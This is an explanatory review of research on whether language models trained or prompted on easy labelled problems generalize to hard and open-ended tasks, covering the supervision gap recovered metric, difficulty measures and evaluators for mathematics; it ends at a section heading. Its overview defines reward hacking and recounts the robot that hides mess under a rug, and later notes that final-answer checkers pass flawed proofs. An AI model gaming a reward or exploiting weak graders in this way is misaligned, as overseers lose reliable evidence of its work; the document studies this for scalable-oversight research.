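# Does generalization from easy to hard supervision survive the move to open-ended generation?

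## What the question asks and how it can be measured

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a language model performs on hard problems after being trained or prompted only with labelled easy ones. It matters because labels, the correct answers or grades from which a model learns, take longer to produce and become less reliable as problems get harder. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* that in sufficiently specialised areas of physics, people who have or are pursuing doctorates can get as many as 40% of questions wrong. If a model that has learned from school questions also does well on university ones, people can focus on labels they can get right. Most of the evidence that this works comes from multiple-choice questions and short answers. Proofs, essays, programs and long sequences of actions are harder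 to grade, because a mistake can occur anywhere and there is no single correct version to compare them with.

Scalable oversight is the wider problem of how to supervise a model on tasks that people cannot reliably grade. Dario Amodei and colleagues posed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) with the example of a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can inspect every training example for that long. The designers therefore use a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that hides the mess under a rug scores as well as one that removes it. In this example, the grader has the skill to judge the work but not the time. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues shifted the emphasis to skill in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), where they wrote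 of systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches. Developers can train a model on tasks that people can grade and rely on what it learns to generalize to tasks they can't, or they can improve the grading, for instance by splitting a hard judgment into smaller ones. Bowkis and colleagues use the term "scalable oversight" only for improved grading, while Hase and colleagues treat easy-to-hard generalization as an answer to the same problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no known case of a frontier laboratory using protocols for improved grading in production.

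### How easy labels reach a model

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of labelled examples. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the examples in the prompt, before the new question. Hase and colleagues used ten such examples for multiple-choice science questions. Ten examples can hardly teach a model university physics, and Hase and colleagues conclude that the examples bring out knowledge the model picked up in its original training. Researchers call this elicitation, and it can only work where the model already has the knowledge.

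A developer can also use easy labels to train an evaluator, a second model that scores the first model's outputs. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu et al., 2024) uses outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, and process reward models, which score each step. A preference reward model learns from human choices between responses and scores a response without a reference answer. In best-of-n, the developer samples n outputs and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest, without changing the model that wrote them. In reinforcement learning, the score is used as a reward, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

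Some answers are checkable, which means a program can mark them right or wrong by comparing them with a reference. The result can then serve as the reward in training, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In mathematics, the program usually checks only the final answer. Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which that answer is right, regardless of the reasoning before it. Any of these rewards can lead to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the intended task.

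### Difficulty, openness and the cost of finding an error

Moving from an exam question to a research task usually makes the problem harder and the output more open-ended, and errors take more work to find. If an experiment changes all three at once and the model fails, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

A problem from *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish them. The task is to find the largest number of cells in a 9 by 9 board that someone can cut along both diagonals without the board falling into pieces. The multiple-choice version lists 18, 21, 24 and 15, while the numerical version requires the model to produce 21 without any options. A grader with the answer key can check an answer to either version quickly.

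If the problem asks for a proof, the response must show that 21 cells can be cut without a piece dropping out, and that no more can. Cutting a cell on the rim frees a small triangle, so every cut cell must lie inside the rim, and its corners are among the 64 interior grid points. These points start as 64 separate groups, and each cut cell links its four corners. If earlier cuts had already connected two of those corners, the new cut would close a loop and a piece would drop out. Each cut must therefore join four separate groups into one, which lowers the number of groups by three. Starting from 64, this can happen at most 21 times. An arrangement that reaches 21 completes the proof: the 16 cells where rows 2, 4, 6 and 8 meet columns 2, 4, 6 and 8, the four where rows 3 and 7 meet columns 3 and 7, and the centre cell. A model could omit the arrangement or get the step about loops wrong and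 still end on 21, and a program that checks only the last line would mark the response correct.

As a research question, the task might be to find out what happens on boards of other sizes and shapes. The same counting gives an upper limit of n(n − 2)/3, rounded down, for an n by n board, but this limit can't always be reached. On a 6 by 6 board it is 8, and no arrangement of 8 cells works. Whoever takes on the question has to notice without an answer key that the limit is not a general answer, and also has to decide whether a formula, a bound or a method for special cases would count as a good result.

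Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formalize openness using A(Q), the set of all correct outputs for a question Q. Grading a response means deciding whether it belongs to A(Q). If the set has one member, comparing strings is enough. If it has many, a human or automated grader must match meanings or judge the response directly. A multiple-choice question avoids this difficulty by showing the model one member of A(Q) among wrong alternatives, so the model has to tell answers apart instead of producing one. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on the answer options without the questions, and it picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam benchmark on which guessing gives 10%.

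The format of a question can therefore change a model's score even when the problem stays the same. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to compute an answer than when they chose one for the same problem, depending on the model and on how faulty answer keys were treated. Chen and colleagues collected problems that a model had failed in all of 64 attempts. When the model was given four options to choose from, its accuracy rose to 33.8%, though guessing would give 25%.

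Paired formats need care because changing the format can also change the task. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) pose a random-walk problem in three formats. The model must prove a given formula in the first, compute the formula in the second, and choose the most useful theorem from a list in the third. A model can get the multiple-choice version right without being able to do either of the others.

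"Open-ended" also has a narrow sense. Chen and colleagues apply it to the free-answer board problem, which has exactly one right answer. In the fuller sense, open-ended generation means producing a long output, such as a proof, essay, program or sequence of actions, that has many acceptable forms and no single reference answer. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) observes that such outputs may also satisfy some aspects of a request and miss others.

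How open-ended a task is does not determine how hard its answers are to check. A request for a graph that contains a cycle has infinitely many correct answers, and each is quick to check. The sum of two 900-digit numbers has one correct answer, but according to Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, checking it without an answer key often takes as much work as doing the addition. Fact-checking every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay. For the same reason, a model's good prose is weak evidence of transfer to tasks that are hard to grade. Bowkis and colleagues class writing as a task that lacks clear criteria but that people judge well, so developers can train for it directly. They worry about tasks where human judgment is systematically wrong.

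Difficulty can be defined for people or for language models. Hase and colleagues define it by people's ability to label a problem correctly, and approximate that with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and other measures. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates difficulty from the results of thousands of language models. It uses a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)), where θ is the ability of the language model and β is the difficulty of the question. The two kinds of measure can agree poorly. The number of reasoning steps correlates with β at 0.49 on one set of grade-school word problems and at −0.08 on a set of competition problems. The human measure suits research on oversight because people write the labels, but a result about data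 that people find easy may not hold for data that models find easy.

### The supervision gap recovered

Hase and colleagues measure easy-to-hard generalization by the supervision gap recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from training on hard data that training on easy data achieves:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on the same hard test problems. Easy is the model's score after training or prompting with easy labelled data, Hard is its score after training or prompting with hard labelled data, and Unsupervised is its score with no labelled examples. On exam questions, SGR was usually between 70% and 100%.

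Suppose the unsupervised, easy and hard scores are 50, 58 and 60. Easy data gained 8 points of a possible 10, so SGR is 80%. With scores of 60, 61.5 and 62, SGR is 1.5/2, or 75%. The second figure is much less reliable, because a one-point change in the easy score would move it to 25% or 125%, while the same change would move the first only to 70% or 90%. Errors of that size are common. An accuracy near 60% has a standard error of two points on 600 test questions, roughly the number of college-level questions Hase and colleagues had, although testing every model on the same questions cancels some of it. They had so few hard questions that they limited their fine-tuning runs to 160 examples to leave enough for the test.

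SGR also doesn't measure how accurate a model is. In the 80% case, the model trained on easy data still gets 42 questions in 100 wrong. The ratio is also based on the assumption that training on hard data gives the best result. Sun and colleagues declined to use it because models trained only on easier problems sometimes beat models trained on the full range, and a ratio above 100% can't be interpreted as a share.

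The main obstacle for open-ended tasks is obtaining reliable labels. Calculating SGR requires trusted hard labels both to train the comparison model and to score the test. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels. Bowkis and colleagues conclude more generally that transfer to a task cannot be measured directly if nobody can evaluate performance on it.

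Researchers can partly address this question with sandwiching, a design that Bowman and colleagues adapted from a proposal by Ajeya Cotra. The model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than a group of experts, who take no part until they grade the outcome at the end. In their first trial, Bowman and colleagues replaced the experts with existing labels for multiple-choice questions, which made the experiment feasible but left open-ended work untested.

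### A crossed design

To separate difficulty from openness, researchers could train copies of one model on different data, keeping the subject and number of examples fixed, and then test every copy on the same hard open-ended tasks. The scores below are invented.

| Training data | Example | Score on hard open tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Task alone | 30 |
| Easy closed | School problems with numerical answers | 36 |
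| Easy open | Short school proofs with grades | 42 |
| Hard open | Olympiad proofs with expert grades | 45 |

With these numbers, easy proofs recover 12 of 15 points, an SGR of 80%, and easy numerical problems recover 6 of 15, or 40%. Training on hard proofs instead of easy ones adds 3 points, which reflects difficulty, while training on easy proofs instead of easy numerical problems adds 6, which reflects format. Researchers could test how the effort needed to find an error affects grading by giving some graders an hour and others a week. Without the last row, training on hard proofs, which is expensive, a study can still compare numerical training with proof training, but it cannot tell how much of the available gain either one captured.

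Most studies cover only some of these cells. Hase and colleagues trained on easy and on hard questions and tested on hard ones, almost always in closed formats. Sun and colleagues varied difficulty within competition mathematics and graded the final answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varies both the type of prompt (mathematics, web or chat) and the source of reward, and tests on both checkable and open-ended tasks, but none of its training configurations separates easy prompts from hard ones. Chen and colleagues kept the problems the same and changed the format. A model solved 11.1% of the original free-answer problems after training on four-option versions and 18.9% after training on fill-in-the-blank versions. Because it had already trained on the same problems and answers, memory may account for part of the gain, though their full method also raised scores on other benchmarks.

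### Three claims under one name

"It generalizes" can mean that the model's skill transfers, so that after training on easy problems it writes better solutions to hard ones. The crossed design tests this directly.

Easy-to-hard generalization can also mean that an evaluator trained on easy solutions still picks out good solutions to hard problems. Sun and colleagues, who trained evaluators on easier competition mathematics, expected evaluators to generalize better than generators because they considered evaluating easier than generating. That assumption is plausible for a numerical solution but doubtful for Wei's essay. Whether evaluators generalize matters in practice because human review of every output would cost too much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes developers delegating oversight to cheaper AI judges, which will typically be weaker than the systems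 they oversee.

The remaining claim is that a score on short answers predicts the quality of open-ended work. This is a claim about measurement and need not involve training. The prediction can be poor even between two short formats. Chandak and colleagues compared multiple-choice marks with the correctness of the same model's free-form answers on the hardest level of a competition mathematics benchmark. Agreement was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and in 85% of the mismatches the multiple-choice answer was marked correct but the free-form answer was wrong. A full proof is even less like a multiple-choice answer than a free-form numerical answer is.

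One of these claims can be true while another is false. Training on numerical problems might improve a model's proofs, but by less than its final-answer accuracy suggests. An evaluator might rank numerical solutions well but overlook the missing arrangement in the board proof. If a study reports only final-answer accuracy on hard problems, drawing a conclusion about proofs requires assuming that short-answer scores predict proof quality.

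## Fine-tuning experiments on exam questions

The optimistic view of easy-to-hard generalization comes largely from exam questions. Hase and colleagues tested Meta's open Llama 2 models and found that easy labelled questions improved their answers to hard questions nearly as much as hard ones did. Kordi and colleagues trained newer models in 2025 and found that the benefit faded as the test questions moved further from the training questions in difficulty. Some models ended up worse than before training. The main results of both studies come from short answers, so they don't establish what happens with proofs or essays. But the reasons for their disagreement affect how far the optimistic result extends.

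### Four sets of questions with short answers

Hase and colleagues used four public datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions for US school grades 3 to 8. MMLU is a broad exam benchmark, from which they took 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and computer science. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts, and GSM8K consists of school word problems with numerical answers.

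The questions were sorted by seven measures of difficulty, though no dataset had all seven. Six reflect difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is the probability that smaller models assign to the right answer, averaged over different amounts of training. On GSM8K, problems with two or three steps counted as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. The measures often disagreed about which questions were hard, and on ARC the correlation between the model-based measure and any human one was at most 0.14. Even so, accuracy was lower on harder questions by nearly every measure.

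In the main experiments, the prompt contained ten solved questions for ARC and MMLU and eight for the other two datasets. Hase and colleagues also tried two light forms of training on 160 examples. One was to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that picks an answer from the model's internal activations, and leave the model unchanged. The other was to train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the original weights stayed fixed. Training the adapter took about 12 updates.

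The experiments scored only the model's answers, not its explanations. For ARC and MMLU, the model wrote nothing. A program placed each of the four options after the question and recorded which one the model gave the highest probability. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the model usually wrote out its reasoning, up to 100 or 300 tokens (word fragments), but the program extracted only the final "yes", "no" or number and compared it with the correct answer. A model that made two errors in a word problem would therefore receive full marks if the errors cancelled out.

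### How much the easy labels recovered

The table gives the supervision gap recovered (SGR) for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with solved questions in the prompt. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Measure of difficulty | SGR on hard questions | SGR on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School grade | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC | Expert rating | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
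| ARC | Type of thinking | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU | High school or college | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA | Reasoning steps | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
| GSM8K | Reasoning steps | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

Every SGR estimate is above 70%, but some intervals are very wide. The interval for hard StrategyQA questions runs from below zero to above 150%. For hard questions in both StrategyQA and MMLU, SGR does not differ significantly from zero at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.079). The strongest evidence comes from ARC, the least advanced of the science exams.

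The datasets also differed in how much solved examples improved accuracy. When Hase and colleagues drew examples and test questions from all levels of difficulty, solved examples raised accuracy from 86% to 92% on ARC, from 48% to 57% on MMLU, and from 5% to 56% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples are unlikely to teach a model that much arithmetic, so most of the GSM8K gain probably came from getting an untuned model to write out a solution in a usable form. Easy and hard examples share that form, which would raise SGR even if their difficulty mattered for everything else.

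Fine-tuning also worked least well on GSM8K. With adapters, SGR was between 70% and 100% on the other three datasets but lower on hard GSM8K problems. When tested on GSM8K problems of every difficulty, models trained on easy problems did as well as models trained on hard ones, so the shortfall was confined to problems with many steps. GSM8K is the closest these experiments come to open-ended generation, because it is the only one of the four datasets where the model had to produce an answer instead of choosing one. But we can't tell from a single dataset whether that caused the shortfall.

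Hase and colleagues report that the effect holds across model sizes. On college questions, SGR was 109% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 75% for the 13-billion one and 97% for the 70-billion one, and the scores after easy and hard examples never differed by more than 0.4 points. With a difference that small, an SGR of 75% implies that hard examples raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score by less than two points, so neither kind of example changed its score on college questions much.

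Larger jumps in difficulty reduced the benefit. The largest model recovered 97% of the gap on college questions with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade examples, and 57% with third-grade examples. The first drop coincides with a change of dataset, from MMLU to ARC, so difficulty may not explain all of it. The second drop happened within ARC. If the gap on college questions was about as large as on MMLU as a whole, the second drop is roughly one and a half points of accuracy, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the table. Hase and colleagues conclude only that performance "may begin to decline" when the difference in difficulty is large enough.

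Hase (2024) put the result more strongly in a public summary, *The unreasonable effectiveness of easy training data*, on the Allen Institute for AI website. The post said that scores on college questions were "almost as good" after training on third-grade questions as after training on college questions. An SGR of 57% is compatible with that statement because the whole gap was only a few points wide.

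### The price and reliability of labels

If easy labels are nearly as useful as hard ones, a developer may do better by buying more easy labels. Hase and colleagues tested this with linear probes, assuming that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one. They compared, for instance, 40 easy examples with 20 hard ones and measured accuracy on hard questions. Training on easy data gave higher accuracy more often than not. The exceptions were StrategyQA and the ARC questions sorted by type of thinking, where hard data matched or outperformed easy data as the budget grew.

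Hase and colleagues then added errors to the MMLU training labels, always making hard labels wrong twice as often as easy ones. Easy data became the better choice once 10% of easy labels and 20% of hard labels were wrong. Error rates like these occur in practice. They cite estimates that experts answer about 90% of MMLU questions correctly and at most 72% of difficult graduate-level science questions.

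This experiment suggests that a team that can't get correct hard labels may be better off training on easy ones, even if SGR is well below 100%. However, the labeling errors were simulated. Real graders may repeat the same kind of mistake, and a model could learn that pattern.

### The elicitation hypothesis

Hase and colleagues suggest that language models may represent whether a text is true in much the same way across subjects and levels of difficulty. If so, a few easy examples with correct answers could elicit a model's knowledge about much harder questions by leading it to use that representation when it chooses an answer. Third-grade science questions might then work as well as college physics questions.

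The examples seem to do more than show the model what an answer should look like. To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT generate trivial questions in the same formats as MMLU and StrategyQA, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow. If only format mattered, every correctly formatted prompt should work equally well. But accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin. On StrategyQA, hard examples did not help the largest Llama 2 model, although their format was correct.

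The test suggests that format isn't the whole explanation, but it covered only two datasets, and GSM8K, where the model went from 5% to 56%, was not one of them. The test also doesn't show directly that models use a representation of truth, which Hase and colleagues offer as a possible mechanism, citing other researchers' work on it.

Hase and colleagues say they were not trying to make models answer questions whose answers were absent from the training data. They treat the score a model reaches with hard examples as an upper bound. If the model lacks the knowledge a question requires, it fails with hard examples too, so SGR doesn't count that failure against easy examples. The result may not extend to tasks that require a new argument, as many proofs do, because the model may have no stored answer to bring out.

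Contamination makes it harder to tell generalization from recall. If a model's original training data included the test questions and their answers, easy examples may only prompt it to recall them. Hase and colleagues noticed that Qwen-72B, another open model they tested, appeared to have trained on StrategyQA questions with worked reasoning. They suggest a cleaner test, in which the easy examples concern the past and the hard questions concern events after the model's training data ends. They also point out that answer keys become less reliable as questions get harder, which weakens experiments at the difficulty levels where easy supervision would be most useful.

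### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues estimated each question's difficulty from which language models got it wrong. For each dataset, they collected results for between 4,354 and 5,870 language models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that lists benchmark scores. They then applied item response theory, which exam boards use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. They used a version called the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between the language model's ability and the question's difficulty. The chance is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 12% when ability is two units lower. A fitting procedure finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers. When every language model answers every question, ranking the questions by estimated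 difficulty is essentially the same as ranking them by how many language models failed them.

Estimating difficulty from only a quarter of the models gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations of at least 0.998. Two newer Qwen3 models, which had played no part in the estimates, also did worse on questions rated as harder. More elaborate versions of item response theory worked badly, and one placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale.

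The six datasets were ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), the most difficult problems in MATH (a benchmark of competition problems), BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning tasks), and MuSR (questions about long stories such as murder mysteries). Kordi and colleagues divided each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on each group and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all of which were instruction-tuned (already trained to follow requests).

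Gains were largest when the training and test questions were close in difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on the easiest group of questions did well on neighbouring groups but much worse from the middle of the difficulty scale upwards. Training on the hardest BIG-Bench Hard questions lowered scores on the easy ones. When training and test questions differed widely in difficulty, models often scored lower than they had before fine-tuning. But on ARC, almost no training group changed the scores, and on GSM8K, Qwen models showed moderate transfer and Llama models showed little.

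### Human difficulty and model difficulty

Kordi and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with Hase and colleagues to how difficulty is measured. One third-grade ARC question asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. It falls in the hardest tenth by their model-based measure, and large Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models both got it wrong. An eighth-grade question about the harm a dam can cause falls in the easiest tenth. In the datasets they plotted, questions at any one human difficulty level were spread almost evenly over the ten model-based difficulty groups.

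*RIDE* (2025) also found a weak relationship between difficulty for models and for people. Its estimates of the difficulty of mathematics problems, based on the answers of 35 models, had a correlation of only 0.34 with human ratings. Research reviewed in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) indicates that the relationship depends on the subject and the test. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models judged difficulty directly for medical, language and school exams. Their estimates agreed more with each other than with students' results, and larger models were not reliably better.

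In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked participants which of two questions was harder and compared their votes with difficulty estimates based on models' results. The votes and estimates agreed best on GSM8K. The correlation was weak on ARC, but part of this may come from noise in the human ratings, since many participants said they couldn't easily rank pairs of ARC questions.

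If a set of third-grade questions includes many that models find hard, examples that are easy for people cover a wide range of difficulty for the model. That would explain why Hase and colleagues saw so little difference between easy and hard examples. The result would still be useful for oversight, but it would be less reassuring about future tasks that are hard for both people and models, where no easy example resembles the test.

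The measure of difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also used a model-based measure and report that their result held. But that measure came from only four small models, and comparing the easiest 30% of questions with the hardest 30% is a coarser test than using ten groups. Ding and colleagues rated competition mathematics problems by the share of students who solved them, and still found that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo worked best when training and test difficulty matched. Gains can therefore cluster near the training difficulty even when difficulty is based on people's results.

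### Finer groups, different starting points

A study with only two or three difficulty levels averages over small and large differences in difficulty. A hard high-school question may be almost as hard as an easy college question. Ten groups make it possible to compare the extremes. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with the decline that Hase and colleagues saw with eighth-grade and third-grade examples. Finer groups can explain why Kordi and colleagues report a steady decline while Hase and colleagues mention only the beginning of one.

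Ding and colleagues trained one model on each of seven difficulty groups and interpolated the values between groups, so their results are coarser than they look. They also subtracted the score of a single model trained on a random mix of difficulties. A group can therefore show a loss even when training on it improved the model, as long as mixed training improved it more.

The starting models differed too. Hase and colleagues mainly used base models, which have had no training in following instructions. A base model can do badly on a test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and a few examples correct that. An instruction-tuned model has already had this kind of help. If easy examples work by elicitation, they should do little when earlier training has already brought out the model's knowledge. The near-zero changes on ARC fit this explanation. But Hase and colleagues got similar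 results with a version of Llama 2 trained on human feedback, so instruction tuning alone doesn't remove the effect.

Fine-tuning can also lower scores for reasons unrelated to difficulty. When Kordi and colleagues trained on the solutions supplied with MATH, every model's score fell well below its starting point. They then replaced those solutions with correct ones written by Qwen and Llama models, so that the training text resembled the models' own style. They describe this step only for MATH, so mismatched style could account for some of the losses on other datasets. Their training also changed the model far more than the methods of Hase and colleagues did. It adjusted every weight over five passes through the data, or about 750 updates for a group of MMLU-Pro questions, although each update was small.

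The two studies also measure different things. Hase and colleagues use SGR to measure the share of hard training's benefit that easy training provides, while Kordi and colleagues measure whether training on one level improves on no training. If a base model scores 48 before training, 56 after easy training and 57 after hard training, SGR is 8/9, or 89%. Now suppose an instruction-tuned model scores 60 before training, 59 after easy training and 60 after hard training. Easy training is again only one point worse than hard training, but neither improves the model. Kordi and colleagues would record a loss from easy training, and SGR would be undefined because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

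Kordi and colleagues didn't have separate training and test questions within each group, so they can't calculate SGR exactly from their results. The nearest substitute for training on the hardest group is training on the group just below it. Comparing a base model with an instruction-tuned model on the same ten groups, using the same training method, would separate these explanations, but neither study did this. On the existing evidence, the starting models and the heavier fine-tuning probably account for many of the scores below the baseline, while the finer groups reveal a decline that both studies found.

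### When harder examples work better

The amount of training data also matters. In *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned mathematics models on different quantities of data and measured difficulty by the length of the reference solution. Removing the hardest tenth of the examples improved results when there was little data but worsened them when there was a lot. With a lot of data, removing the easiest tenth helped instead.

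They explain this with two sources of error. A model may fail to learn the training problems well enough to solve new ones of the same kind, which is the main danger when hard examples are few. The main danger with easy examples is that the model learns them well but fails to extend what it learned to harder problems. In a controlled experiment with generated arithmetic problems, fine-tuning on relatively easy ones raised scores on easy tests and lowered them on hard tests. Fine-tuning on a small number of very hard problems lowered scores at every level. If this explanation is right, easy data should do comparatively well with the 10 or 160 examples Hase and colleagues used. The explanation also fits their finding that hard data sometimes caught up as the budget grew.

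Reinforcement learning gives another reason to prefer hard problems. Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training favours those that score above the group's average. If every solution is right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from that problem. They ranked GSM8K problems by how often the model failed them and trained on either the easiest or the hardest tenth. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 3.5 points from the easy problems and 34.2 from the hard ones. Its solutions to the easy problems included both right and wrong ones in only 3.7% of training steps, compared with 34.1% for the hard problems.

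The advantage of training on hard problems depends on how much the model can already do. Llama 3.1 8B, which started out much weaker on GSM8K, gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest tenth of problems and 40.3 from training on the hardest tenth. The evidence for transfer to still harder problems is very weak. After training on hard GSM8K problems, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 6 of 15 questions on a competition test within eight attempts (40.0%), up from 5 (33.3%).

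Problems can also be too hard for this method, since a group in which every solution is wrong has no above-average solution either. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) used GRPO to train small models on MATH, whose problems have five difficulty levels. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 29.0% of level 4 problems after training on levels 1 to 3, compared with 12.5% after training on all five levels. Training on levels 1 to 3 also beat training on a random sample of the same size from all levels, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference. Easy-to-hard generalization therefore beat training that included the target level.

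Some claims that hard data generalizes better are about consistency, the probability that a model solves an easy problem given that it solves a harder version of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. In one pair of problems, the easy one is to find how many bedrooms two houses have, and the harder one is to find how many windows those bedrooms have. After fine-tuning on 2,500 GSM8K problems, Llama 3 8B was generally more consistent when more of the problems were hard, though a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy made it more consistent than hard problems alone. A model can become more consistent without solving any more hard problems.

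None of these results removes the difficulty that motivates research on oversight, which is that people can't supply correct answers to some problems. Pikus and colleagues needed a correct answer for every hard problem to reward the model. Their findings can help a developer who has such answers choose among them.

### The problems these datasets leave out

All these experiments depend on answers that a program can check, so researchers often removed problems without them. Ding and colleagues excluded competition problems that asked for a proof, because a proof can't be reduced to a single formula. They also excluded chess puzzles that took more than one move to solve. The remaining problems still vary widely in difficulty but much less in form.

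Kordi and colleagues did try one dataset with freer outputs, IFEval, which asks models to write text that obeys stated rules, such as a summary that avoids certain words. Many responses can satisfy such a request, so the researchers wrote one correct response per request for training. Each of the ten groups contained fewer than 55 examples. The models showed no clear sign of learning the task, and the researchers found no consistent pattern of transfer in either direction.

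A change of form may hinder generalization more than a change of difficulty. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the complex problems. When the test required the same procedure in a different representation, training had almost no benefit or made results worse. Two-stage training on data chosen for the purpose restored much of the transfer, which suggests the models could connect the representations but did not do so from the original examples alone.

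## Evaluators trained on easy problems and used on hard ones

In the experiments on exam questions, researchers used easy labels to train the model that answers. Sun and colleagues also used easy labels to train evaluators for competition mathematics and, in a smaller experiment, for programming. Their evaluators helped pick better answers to hard problems from a large set of attempts. When they used an evaluator's scores to train a model, the model's accuracy rose much less on hard problems than on easy ones.

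### Why judging might transfer further than solving

A model solving a hard problem has to find a sequence of steps, one of which may be unlike anything in an easy problem. Checking a solution only requires deciding whether each step follows from the earlier ones, and many of these checks, such as looking for division by zero, are the same at every level of difficulty. An evaluator can also make many errors and still be useful for choosing among attempts, as long as right ones tend to score higher than wrong ones.

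The argument is weaker when the mistake is an omission. If the board proof leaves out its arrangement of 21 cells, every remaining step could still be correct, so an evaluator that scores steps one at a time may miss the gap. A grader trained on whole proofs could learn to notice it. Hard solutions also use theorems that easy ones don't, and an evaluator that doesn't know a theorem's conditions can't check whether they hold.

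Models that are better at solving problems are not always better at judging solutions. *Variation in Verification* (2025) reports a roughly linear relationship between solving and judging ability on problems of medium difficulty. On hard problems, judging performance levelled off even for more capable models.

### Training the evaluators

Sun and colleagues treated levels 1 to 3 of the MATH benchmark as easy and kept the solutions. For levels 4 and 5, they gave the models only the questions. Of their 500 test problems, 262 were hard.

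The generator, the model that writes the answers, was a version of Llemma fine-tuned on solutions to easy problems. Llemma is an open model for mathematics with 7 or 34 billion parameters. The solutions came from two datasets. PRM800K contains solutions by a version of GPT-4, and people labeled each step. MetaMath contains solutions by ChatGPT, and their step labels came from Math-Shepherd, an automatic method.

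The generators lost little from training only on easy examples. With PRM800K, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 12.2% of hard problems after training on easy solutions and 13.0% after training on hard ones. With MetaMath, the figures were 14.9% and 15.3%. Each difference amounts to one or two problems.

To train an outcome reward model, Sun and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each easy question and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. This model learned to predict that label at every token, and its prediction at the last token served as the score. They also trained a process reward model on step labels to predict whether each step was correct, and a combined model on both kinds of data.

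The process and outcome models each beat the other on the task they were trained for. On balanced test sets, where guessing gives 50%, the process model classified 80.4% of steps correctly and the outcome model 64.3%. The process model classified 63.5% of final answers correctly and the outcome model 71.7%. The combined model reached 79.8% on steps and 74.4% on final answers.

The step labels in PRM800K and Math-Shepherd don't mean quite the same thing. People judged the steps themselves for PRM800K, while Math-Shepherd has a model finish the solution from a given step and checks whether it reaches the right answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) distinguishes evaluators that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from those that judge whether a step is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step, so Math-Shepherd may give that step a good label. Its method also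 needs a final answer to check, which a proof usually doesn't have.

A process model scores each step of a solution, and those scores have to be combined into one. Sun and colleagues found that multiplying them worked well for voting and taking the lowest worked well for best-of-n. Multiplying penalises longer solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a solution with five steps scores 0.77 and one with fifty steps scores 0.08. For essays, it isn't clear what counts as a step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that outcome models transfer more easily between subjects, partly because process models often need a new definition of a step for each subject.

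### Choosing an answer by weighted voting

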